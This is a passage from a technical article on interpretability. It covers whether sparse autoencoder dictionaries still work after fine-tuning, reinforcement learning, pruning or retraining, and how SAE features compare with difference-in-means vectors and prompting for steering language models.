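| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

On the chat model, the base model's dictionary explains 8 percentage points less variance than the chat model's own dictionary and uses a quarter more features, but it raises the loss by only 0.02 more. Using the chat model's dictionary on the base model works less well. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a much smaller model, shows a similar pattern.

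These figures leave out the fewer than 1% of activation vectors that are unusually long, mostly those for the marker that opens a text and for line breaks. A dictionary from the other version fails on these, and when they are included, the base dictionary explains only 32.2% of the variance in the chat model. Both dictionaries also did worse on replies that the chat model wrote itself, the kind of text a developer would want to steer, than on the ordinary text used in the test. On those replies, the base dictionary explained 49.7% of the variance and the chat dictionary 54.4%.

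A little extra training fixes most of this. After training on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, the base SAE explained 65.4% of the variance with the long activations included, compared with 69.4% for an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The adapted SAE raised the loss by 0.11, compared with 0.08 for the SAE trained from scratch, though it used fewer features per token.

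For the 8-billion-parameter example, 5 million tokens is 1/200 of the text assumed for a new dictionary. Adapting one layer's dictionary would take about 0.3 GPU-hours, or $1, and adapting all 32 would cost less than $10. The stored activations would take up about 40 gigabytes per layer instead of 8 terabytes.

Google's standard procedure is now to train a dictionary on the base model, then adapt a copy to the chat version. McDougall and colleagues did this for every dictionary in *Gemma Scope 2*. They trained the adapted copies on user prompts from two public collections, with replies written by the matching Gemma model. They report that starting from the base dictionary speeds up training, though they don't say by how much, and makes the base and chat dictionaries directly comparable.

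### Further training on a narrow task

The first Gemma 2B is a warning against assuming that this always works. Its base dictionary fails on the chat version, whose parameters differ from the base model's by an unusually large amount. Further fine-tuning makes the contrast with Mistral even clearer:

| | Mistral 7B, tuned for mathematics | Gemma 2B, tuned for Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity between old and new activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
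| Variance explained, before and after | 68%, 58% | 97%, below zero |
| Rise in loss from reconstruction, before and after | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.51, 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a feature's strength, before and after | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Variance explained below zero means the reconstructions are worse than always guessing the average activation. The Python model had also been chat-tuned first, so the dictionary was tested after two updates. Even so, about a tenth of the sampled Gemma features had strengths that correlated above 0.8 between the two models. A single feature can apparently keep responding to the same text after the dictionary as a whole has failed.

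Comparing activations before and after an update is a cheap first test, but a high similarity doesn't guarantee that the features stayed the same. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, using at most 2,000 examples for each. He left the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries unchanged and compared both the raw activations and the lists of feature strengths. These are the cosine similarities for the three larger tasks at the end of training:

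| Task | Activations, layer 22 | Feature strengths, layer 7 | Feature strengths, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |

When two activations of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. That is a sizeable change by the standards of steering. The SAE's thresholds can amplify it, because a small shift is enough to switch a feature on or off if its strength was near the threshold.

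Fine-tuning is supposed to change what the model computes, and some of the drop to 0.557 must reflect that, so the figure doesn't mean that almost half the dictionary broke. When a feature stops being active on a sentence, the model may no longer represent the concept there, or the concept's direction may have moved. The frozen dictionary gives the same reading in both cases. Chopra also found disruption in features with no obvious connection to the task, so a developer can't assume that a feature is unaffected just because it seems unrelated to the new training data.

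### Reinforcement learning

Developers now train many models, especially reasoning models, with long periods of reinforcement learning. The direct test of whether a dictionary still works after such training would be to freeze the base model's dictionary and measure it on the trained model. The experiments so far are similar to this test but not identical, and they suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs features less than imitation does.

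Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two versions of the same base model on the same mathematics data. One learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating complete worked solutions. The other learned by reinforcement learning, from whether its final answers were correct. The team did this for Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, then trained crosscoders, which learn one direction per model for each feature. For every feature it computed

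$$r = \frac{\lVert d^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in a direction. A feature that both models share equally has a ratio of 0.5, and one that exists only in the tuned model has a ratio of 1.

Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features above 0.8 and a smaller group near zero, which the model apparently no longer used. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. The counts may be inflated because these crosscoders used the kind of sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues found could shrink a direction by mistake. This flaw affects the results for both kinds of training, so the difference between them is more reliable than the counts themselves.

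In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Qwen2.5 1.5B before and during reinforcement learning on mathematics, then trained one SAE per layer on the pooled activations. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas.

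Those features already worked in the original model. Adding the features' directions to its activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Most of that gain came from formatting, since the share of correct answers in any format changed much less.

This suggests that the model kept using much the same directions, but it doesn't prove that a dictionary trained only on the original model would have fitted the later checkpoints, because the SAE was trained on them too. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models of up to 32 billion parameters. It reports that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning teaches new ones.

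A dictionary trained on the base model should therefore work better after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. But many reasoning models go through both, and the feature-level experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and far less training than leading companies use. For a developer with a heavily trained model, the evidence is a reason to try adapting the old dictionary before training a new one.

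### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's parameters to zero to make it smaller or faster. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the parameters closest to zero. A method called Wanda also considers the inputs that each parameter multiplies.

Suppose one parameter is 0.5 and multiplies an input that is usually around 10, while another is 1 and multiplies an input of around 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the first, because 0.5 is smaller than 1, and the layer's output changes by about 5. Wanda removes the second, and the output changes by about 0.1.

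Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why this matters for a dictionary that stays fixed. If $\Delta W$ is the change to a layer's parameters and $x$ is the layer's input, they define the perturbation energy as the average squared change in the output:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W\, x \rVert^2$$

Let $E$ be the SAE's average squared reconstruction error before pruning and $E'$ the error afterwards. Their bound is equivalent to

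$$\sqrt{E'} \le \sqrt{E} + (1 + K)\,\varepsilon$$

where $K$ limits how much the SAE's output can change for a given change in its input. Magnitude pruning ignores $x$ and so tends to produce a larger $\varepsilon$. The bound doesn't strictly cover the Gemma dictionaries in the team's experiments, because they use thresholds. A feature that crosses its threshold jumps from zero to a positive strength, so no finite $K$ exists. As a rough guide, it still fits the results.

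Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested Google's published dictionaries on pruned models. For Gemma 3 1B with half its parameters removed, they found:

| Pruning | Variance unexplained | Active features per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 11.4 | 64 |
| Wanda | 2.4% | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Magnitude | 7.7% | 4.5 | Over 1 million |

They conclude that people can keep their existing dictionaries on models pruned with Wanda, up to this level. The last column makes that hard to accept for this model. A perplexity of 64 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 64 tokens, and at 34,020 it can barely predict text. The dictionary reconstructed the activations of a badly damaged model almost perfectly. Wanda did less damage to Gemma 2 2B, roughly doubling its perplexity, and the unexplained variance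 rose from 26.7% to 37.3%. Magnitude pruning raised it to 53.3%.

Reconstruction also says little about whether a feature can still control anything. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili ran two tests from SAEBench that come closer to steering. In one, they switch off the features behind a misleading cue and see whether a classifier stops relying on it. In the other, they switch off the features for one category and see whether they damage only that category's classifier. These are the average scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, with half the parameters removed:

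| Pruning | Model's predictions preserved | Removing a misleading cue | Affecting one category only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the reconstruction score by less than 3%, but it lowered the other two scores by 57% and 79%. Pruning with Wanda didn't lower the reconstruction score at all, but it lowered the other two by 21% and 28%. A developer who checked only reconstruction would have missed most of the damage. Averaged over all the tests, the damage was greater in the middle layers, a common choice for steering, than in early or late ones.

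Training a new dictionary after a model is pruned may not help much. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared the original SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with new ones trained after Wanda pruning. The new SAEs were only slightly better overall, and the originals did better on some measures. The researchers also found that removing a quarter of the SAE's own parameters reduced accuracy only slightly, but this makes the dictionary smaller and doesn't adapt it to the changed model.

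Borobia and colleagues also report that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. They trained new SAEs on the pruned models and looked for features that matched the originals. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's parameters, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. This is surprising because Gerasimov and colleagues found that rare features were less stable than common ones when only the random seed changed.

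Rare features may match across models because the SAEs shared a starting point. Borobia and colleagues used the same seed as the reference for comparisons across models, while SAEs with different seeds matched on fewer than 4% of features even without pruning. If two SAEs start from the same random directions, training changes the rarely active ones least, so these may match only because they have moved little. The result is therefore weak evidence that rare features are safe to reuse.

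Quantization, another common way to compress a model, stores its parameters with fewer bits. These pruning results don't show how well a dictionary still works after the model is quantized.

### Five generations of training on model-written text

The updates discussed so far happen once, but a model may be updated many times. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when changes accumulate. They trained Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on about 5 million tokens of text written by the previous generation.

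Any further training would change the activations, so the team also trained a control from the same starting model, using the same number of steps and amount of text, but with fresh real text at each generation. The team measured damage at each generation as the difference between the control and the model trained on model-written text. By the fifth generation, the perplexity of the model trained on model-written text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

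The team then tested the original SAE both frozen and after further training on each new generation. On Pythia, the frozen SAE got steadily worse. It explained less variance than on the control, and its sparsity drifted, across all three widths and all three SAE designs. The widest dictionary degraded most. On Gemma, performance barely changed at an early layer, worsened moderately at a middle layer and worsened a great deal at a late layer.

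Adapting the SAE closed most of the reconstruction gap, even at Gemma's late layer. To test whether individual features had also recovered, the team trained simple classifiers on the feature strengths for 35 tasks, such as recognising a text's language or topic. Some classifiers could use every feature, and others only the best one, two or five.

On Pythia, classifiers that used every feature did about as well as on the control. Those limited to a few features did worse, especially with just one, and adapting the SAE didn't fix this. The information was still in the dictionary but spread across more features. A developer who relied on a single feature for a language would have had a worse one than before, even though the reconstruction still looked good.

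Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind after adaptation, and the two intervention tests gave mixed results on both models. The team trained each line of models only once, so differences between training runs could account for some of these results. Training only on a model's own output is also harsher than what most developers do. The Pythia result is best read as showing that reconstruction quality and the usefulness of features can diverge, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

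### The staleness penalty

The same paper uses a simplified dictionary to separate two reasons why a frozen dictionary might do badly. The new activations may be harder for any dictionary of that size to reconstruct, and the old directions may no longer be the best ones. The staleness penalty is the error due to the second reason.

The simplified dictionary has $k$ perpendicular directions and no sparsity. It reconstructs an activation by keeping whatever lies along those directions and dropping the rest. Let $P_0$ be the projection onto the original directions, $P_t$ the projection onto the best directions for generation $t$, and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The penalty is the error with the old directions minus the error with the best ones:

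$$S_t = \operatorname{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0$$

Its size depends on how far the best directions have turned. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the variances along the main axes of the new activations, and $\Theta_t$ holds the angles between the old and new sets of directions, then

$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\lVert \sin\Theta_t \rVert^2 \;\le\; S_t \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,\lVert \sin\Theta_t \rVert^2$$

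Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 9 along the main axis and 1 perpendicular to it, and the dictionary has one direction. If that direction lies along the main axis, the dictionary misses 1 of the total variance of 10. An update then rotates the main axis by 30 degrees. The two bounds coincide in this case, and the penalty is $(9 - 1) \times \sin^2 30° = 2$. The frozen dictionary now misses 3 out of 10, while one adapted to the update would again miss only 1.

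If the update had doubled both variances without rotating the axis, the penalty would have been zero. This kind of dictionary can therefore still work after a model's activations grow or shrink. However, a real SAE with fixed thresholds would have more or fewer active features, and the steering strength would need adjusting.

Adaptation removes the penalty by turning the directions back into line. That matches the experiments, where most of the reconstruction gap disappeared.

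### Why good reconstruction doesn't preserve a feature's meaning

Reconstruction depends on the whole space that the directions cover, and many sets of directions cover the same space. Take a model in which the direction (1, 0) means "Chinese text" and (0, 1) means "formal style". One dictionary uses exactly those two directions, and a second uses the same pair turned by 45 degrees. For simplicity, both can have negative strengths. A text with 3 units of Chinese and 1 of formal style gives:

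| | Original dictionary | Turned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Direction of feature 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Strengths | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and −1.41 |
| Rebuilt activation | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| After clamping feature 1 to zero | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, and a classifier with access to both features would do equally well with either dictionary. But clamping feature 1 in the original dictionary removes the Chinese without changing the style, while clamping feature 1 in the turned dictionary leaves a third of the Chinese and shifts the style from formal to informal.

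A real SAE is unlikely to turn this far during adaptation, because its feature strengths can't be negative and the pressure to use few features favours directions that each match one concept. Partial mixing is still possible, and it would look much like the Pythia result, with the same information spread over more features. A feature can keep its number and label despite these changes, so a developer can't rely on either to check whether it still represents the same concept.

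### A newly pretrained successor

When a developer pretrains a successor from scratch, the new model has its own coordinates, so the old SAE's directions have no particular meaning in it. If the activation size hasn't changed, the old SAE will still run without an error, but its readings will be meaningless. Google trained a new suite of SAEs for Gemma 3 instead of adapting the one for Gemma 2.

Adapting the old SAE makes little sense here, because its directions are hardly better than random ones as a starting point. The developer can either train a new dictionary or, if the old one was shared across models, as with SharedSAE, attach the new model to it. Either way, the developer has to find the right steering strength again.

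A developer who doesn't know whether a new version descends from the old one can run both on the same text and compare their activations at the same layer. The cosine similarity is usually high for related models and much closer to zero for models from separate training runs.

### Checks before reusing a feature

How much testing a feature needs depends on how the developer steers with it. For adding a fixed multiple of its direction, what matters is whether the direction still has the right effect. For clamping, the encoder's readings have to be right too. A sensible order runs from the cheapest check to the most informative:

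1. **Compare the activations.** Run both versions on the same few thousand passages. A low cosine similarity, like the 0.67 for Gemma 2B, is a strong warning. A high one only justifies going on to the next check. Compare the average length of the activations as well, since the steering strength depends on it.
2. **Measure reconstruction and sparsity.** Use text that the new version wrote, in its normal chat format, and include the opening marker and line breaks. Compare the variance explained and the number of active features with the values for the old version. A developer who only adds fixed directions can skip this.
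3. **Test what activates the feature.** Run the contrasting examples that originally identified it and see whether it still separates them. If other features now separate them better, the concept may have moved or spread out.
4. **Test what the feature does.** Generate text at several steering strengths and measure both the intended effect and the side effects. Include a random direction of the same size, because a large enough push in any direction changes the output.

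If the second or third check fails and the two versions are related, the next step is to adapt the SAE on a few million tokens of the new version's activations. The third and fourth checks then need repeating, because adaptation can change the feature's direction while it repairs the reconstruction. Comparing the old and new directions shows how much the direction changed, but only the fourth check shows whether the feature still steers the model as intended.

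## Can a model be steered as well without a dictionary?

Developers can usually steer a model as well without a dictionary if they know what to change and have examples of it. A steering vector made from 144 short texts costs about a cent. There is little evidence that SAE features steer better than such vectors, and plain prompting beat both on the main benchmark. A dictionary is more useful to developers who don't yet know what to look for.

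### A vector from 144 texts

Researchers call a steering vector made by averaging over contrasting examples a difference-in-means vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made one for each of 500 concepts at each layer they tested, in five steps:

1. GPT-4o mini answered 72 instructions, working the concept into every answer.
2. The model they wanted to steer answered 72 other instructions normally. The team reused these answers for every concept.
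3. The team ran the model on all 144 texts and recorded the activation of every token at one layer.
4. They averaged each group and subtracted the second average from the first.
5. They scaled the result to a length of 1 and tried it at 14 strengths.

The model reads each text in a single forward pass, so computing the vector takes 144 passes. At 200 tokens per text, these passes take about $4.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations on the 8-billion-parameter model, or five GPU-seconds. Training a dictionary for one layer takes nearly 50,000 times as much compute. Wu and colleagues put the cost of their training examples at about \$0.008 per concept, and the GPU time adds less than \$0.005.

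Choosing the strength in step 5 takes more work. The team generated and judged 140 passages per concept, and a developer who steers with an SAE feature has to do much the same.

The method's main weakness is that the vector includes every difference between the two groups of texts. Suppose the direction (1, 0) means "Chinese text" and (0, 1) means "formal style". If the Chinese examples come from newspapers and the English ones from chat messages, the averages might be (4, 2) and (0, 0.5). The vector is then (4, 1.5), and subtracting it makes the text less formal as well as less Chinese. If the English examples also come from newspapers, the averages might be (4, 2) and (0, 2), and the vector is (4, 0).

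### AxBench

AxBench tests steering on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it.

For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept, whether it related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply and a single zero makes it zero. The team chose the steering strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

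In the table, steering scores range from 0 to 2. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
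| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Direction of a linear classifier | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team put it before the user's request. Prompting worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the steering vectors hardly improved.

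The difference-in-means vectors narrowly beat the SAE features, winning on about 59% of concepts with ties counted as half. Both methods scored far below prompting. The strongest single direction came from ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It starts from the same kind of examples but uses gradient descent to find a direction that detects the concept and makes answers containing it more likely. This takes more compute than averaging but doesn't require an SAE.

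Detecting a concept turned out to be quite different from steering toward it. A linear classifier learns the direction that best separates the two groups of texts, but that direction was almost useless for steering. Replacing each labelled SAE feature with the one that best detected the concept in the training texts raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but lowered the average steering score from 0.165 to 0.157. Clamping SAE features instead of adding their directions roughly halved the steering score, to 0.088.

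The source of the concepts affects how much these rankings mean. The concepts came from automatic labels, which often miss the effect of amplifying a feature. A wrong label lowers the SAE feature's score but doesn't hurt the other methods, because they learn from examples of whatever the label describes. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAE result.

AxBench also tests only whether a method can add a concept. This favors prompting, because chat models are trained extensively to do what a prompt asks. The results are weaker evidence about removing something the prompt never asked for, such as the unwanted switch into Chinese that Qwen's researchers suppressed.

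### Choosing features by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes the weak SAE scores to the choice of features. It distinguishes input features, which respond to certain text, from output features, which make the model write certain text. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Amplifying a feature for hair, by contrast, produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

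To find output features, the team multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, which gives the 20 tokens the feature should promote. It then runs the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly. If $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is approximately

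$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Scoring a feature takes six seconds on one GPU. Scoring all 131,072 features in a dictionary would take about 220 GPU-hours, more than it took to train the dictionary, but a developer only has to score the candidates for the concept at hand.

The team then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped features with low output scores:

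| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Well-chosen SAE features easily outscore difference-in-means vectors and come close to ReFT-r1 or overtake it, but the comparison is biased in their favor. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over AxBench appeared before any filtering, probably because the new evaluation used different instructions and a different judge model. The other methods might have gained from those changes too. The filter also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for the other methods still average over all 500. In a separate sample of features from every layer,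 even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. A developer whose concept depends on one of the removed features learns that the feature won't work, which is useful, but still needs another way to steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen worked on the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how often each feature of Gemma 2 9B was active in each post. They labelled a feature with a tag if the feature's activity predicted that tag well. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

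Features with these labels steered far better than AxBench had reported. On several forums they scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. A sample of 100 features with their original automatic labels scored close to AxBench's results, so the improvement doesn't come from an easier test. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Apparently a good label often picks out a feature that also steers, even if the label is based only on which text activates the feature.

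Part of the gain may come from easier concepts. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatic labels, and the prompting scores rose too. The researchers also kept only the best matches and tuned the strength separately for each one. More importantly, they didn't compute difference-in-means vectors for the new concepts, so the experiment can't show which method is better. Computing such a vector for "baseball" requires only a set of posts with that tag and a set without it.

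Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, in this case detection rather than steering. The task was to recognise prompts in which a user wants to do harm. They trained classifiers for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training.

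The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that reads the whole activation can latch onto accidental patterns in its training data, while one limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so. The results went the other way:

- A linear classifier on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data.
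- With about 20 features, it fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap.

A linear classifier on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the raw activations, so the SAE had apparently discarded some of the relevant information.

This, together with other groups' disappointing results, including AxBench, led the team to put basic SAE research aside. It turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. Smith and colleagues suspect that the field has invested too much in SAEs, though they don't call them useless. Google continued to train dictionaries, and some of the same researchers worked on *Gemma Scope 2*, which came out that December.

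Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test is weak evidence about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary classifier, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the dictionary lacks the right concept. He added that many results had changed his mind, not just this one.

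The evidence about steering is indirect. AxBench found directions that detect a concept almost perfectly but hardly steer at all, so a direction that detects a concept poorly could still steer reasonably well. The experiment does show that a dictionary may have no single feature for a concept a developer cares about, even when a direction for it is easy to find from examples.

### Correcting a model's medical errors

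Steering toward a topic is an artificial task, and correcting mistakes would be more valuable. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 short patient cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous and 256 harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazardous cases and missed 79.

A linear classifier on the model's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a detection score of 0.982. The researchers conclude that the model has nearly all the information it needs but often fails to act on it. They then tried to correct the missed cases by steering:

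| Intervention on Qwen 2.5 7B | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Flagged hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 SAE features linked to hazards | 0 | 0 |
| Difference vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Difference vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

The difference vector is the average activation on flagged hazards minus the average on missed ones. At low strength, it did no better than a push in a random direction. At high strength, it helped, but three quarters of the errors remained. The researchers also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named concepts that users can adjust. The best setting of its hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards in one subset but made the model miss 25 of 47 it had flagged. This was no better than changing concepts at random.

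The SAE result is weak evidence about dictionaries in general. The team had no published SAE for this model, so it trained its own on 62,662 tokens, while researchers often use about a billion. The resulting SAE was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active on each token. The team clamped features to only once or twice their average on flagged hazards, which may have been too small a change to have an effect. The output did not change at all, even with random features, which is odd because passing activations through a poor SAE usually disturbs the output by itself. The researchers think later layers compensated for the change.

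The gap between what the model represents and what it does is probably smaller than it looks. Keyword matching counted 45% of hazards as flagged in the model's replies, but a better method of reading the replies raised that to 73%. The classifier's score may also be inflated. Doctors invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only told invented cases from real messages would score 0.83.

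The difference vector's 19 corrections need similar caution because the team computed the vector from the same 144 hazards it then tried to correct. The counts also leave out harmless cases, so steering that made the model more likely to raise the alarm about everything would score well.

Even so, the result fits what Qwen's researchers found when they tried to steer a model toward correct answers. A correct judgement probably depends on several things at once, which a single direction can't capture. Instead of steering, Basu and colleagues suggest using the classifier as a monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

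### Finding features nobody thought to look for

The best argument for training a dictionary is that it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. For example, when Smith and colleagues inspected the SAE features their classifiers relied on, they noticed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They cleaned the data before running the main comparison, so the ordinary classifier benefited from a discovery made with the SAE.

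Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found SAEs promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but then got similar results without an SAE. Marks reports that plain semantic search did well in an exercise where researchers had to work out what was wrong with a model.

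Marks sees more value in dictionaries when the developer knows what is wrong but has no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies too much on gender. If gender and profession go together in nearly all the training examples, there are no clean contrasting groups to average. A researcher with a dictionary can read the feature descriptions and switch off the ones about gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the example shows that the method can work but not that it was needed. Another researcher in the same discussion doubted that the situation arises often, since people with the money to train a dictionary can usually collect better data instead.

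### Many controls at once

Each difference vector needs its own examples, which cost about 1.2 cents per vector. At that price, the $200 for a one-layer dictionary plus $21 for basic descriptions would pay for about 18,000 vectors. Few developers want that many, but Wu and colleagues built collections of about this size, with vectors for 16,000 concepts, and the training examples cost roughly $130 at their price. A developer can add a concept to such a collection without retraining the rest.

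Many of the dictionary's 131,072 features also can't be used to steer the model. But if someone else has already published a dictionary, as Google has for Gemma, the developer pays nothing for training, and searching for a feature costs about as little as making a vector.

Ostermann and colleagues reviewed the literature on adapting models and found mixed evidence that several interventions work well together, whether their directions come from dictionaries or difference vectors. They judge that difference vectors are more reliable and need less data and compute, while dictionary features generalize better to new situations.

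### Seeing what else a vector touches

A dictionary can also help developers check a vector they already have. In the newspaper example, a developer with features for Chinese text and formal style could break the vector (4, 1.5) into its two parts and drop the unwanted one.

*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) reports using an SAE to break down an existing anger vector for GPT-2 XL. A single anger feature from the SAE gave a better trade-off than the original vector. This direct comparison favors the dictionary, but it covers only one concept in an old and fairly small model.

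The check can miss features that the vector reduces, because SAE strengths can't be negative. If the Chinese examples had been less formal than the English ones, the vector might have been (4, −1.5), and running the encoder on it would show the Chinese part but not the loss of formality. It is safer to run the encoder on the two groups of texts separately and compare the average strengths.

Developers can also find side effects by reading the steered text. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made difference vectors for 20 behaviours, such as planning carefully or improvising, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters. Vectors computed from the model's final responses often added unwanted traits, such as dismissiveness or low effort. Vectors computed from short explanations of why someone would choose each behaviour had fewer of these side effects.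 The researchers identified the problem with a language model as judge and fixed it by changing the examples, without a dictionary.

### What a simple vector still requires

A difference-in-means vector needs no dictionary, but it is specific to one layer of one model, as an SAE feature is. To reuse ReFT-r1 directions across models, Wu and colleagues fitted a linear map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The translated directions scored 0.541, compared with 0.630 for directions trained on the larger model. Fitting the map first required directions for thousands of concepts in both models.

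The texts used to make a steering vector work with any model, so a developer who keeps them can make a new vector for each model update in a few seconds of GPU time, then choose the strength again. This is much less work than retraining or adapting a dictionary and checking whether its features still mean the same thing.

The developer still needs access to the forward pass, both to compute the vector and to use it. Someone who can only exchange text with a model could write all 144 examples but couldn't turn them into a vector. They could still use prompting, the method that scored highest in AxBench.

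## Why does steering need the forward pass, and what can an API user do instead?

Steering changes activations between layers of the model, where commercial APIs don't give users access. Users can instead change the prompt and, on some models, influence how each token is chosen. That is often enough to get the output they want, although almost certainly no prompt reproduces the activations of a steered model. Anthropic and Goodfire have each let outsiders use a steered model remotely, but Anthropic's public demonstration lasted a day and Goodfire has retired its API.

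### Reading and writing in the middle of a pass

Training a dictionary requires reading the model's activations, since the SAE learns to reconstruct them. Steering with the dictionary requires writing to the activations, because the changed activation has to replace the original before the next layer starts, and clamping a feature requires both reading and writing.

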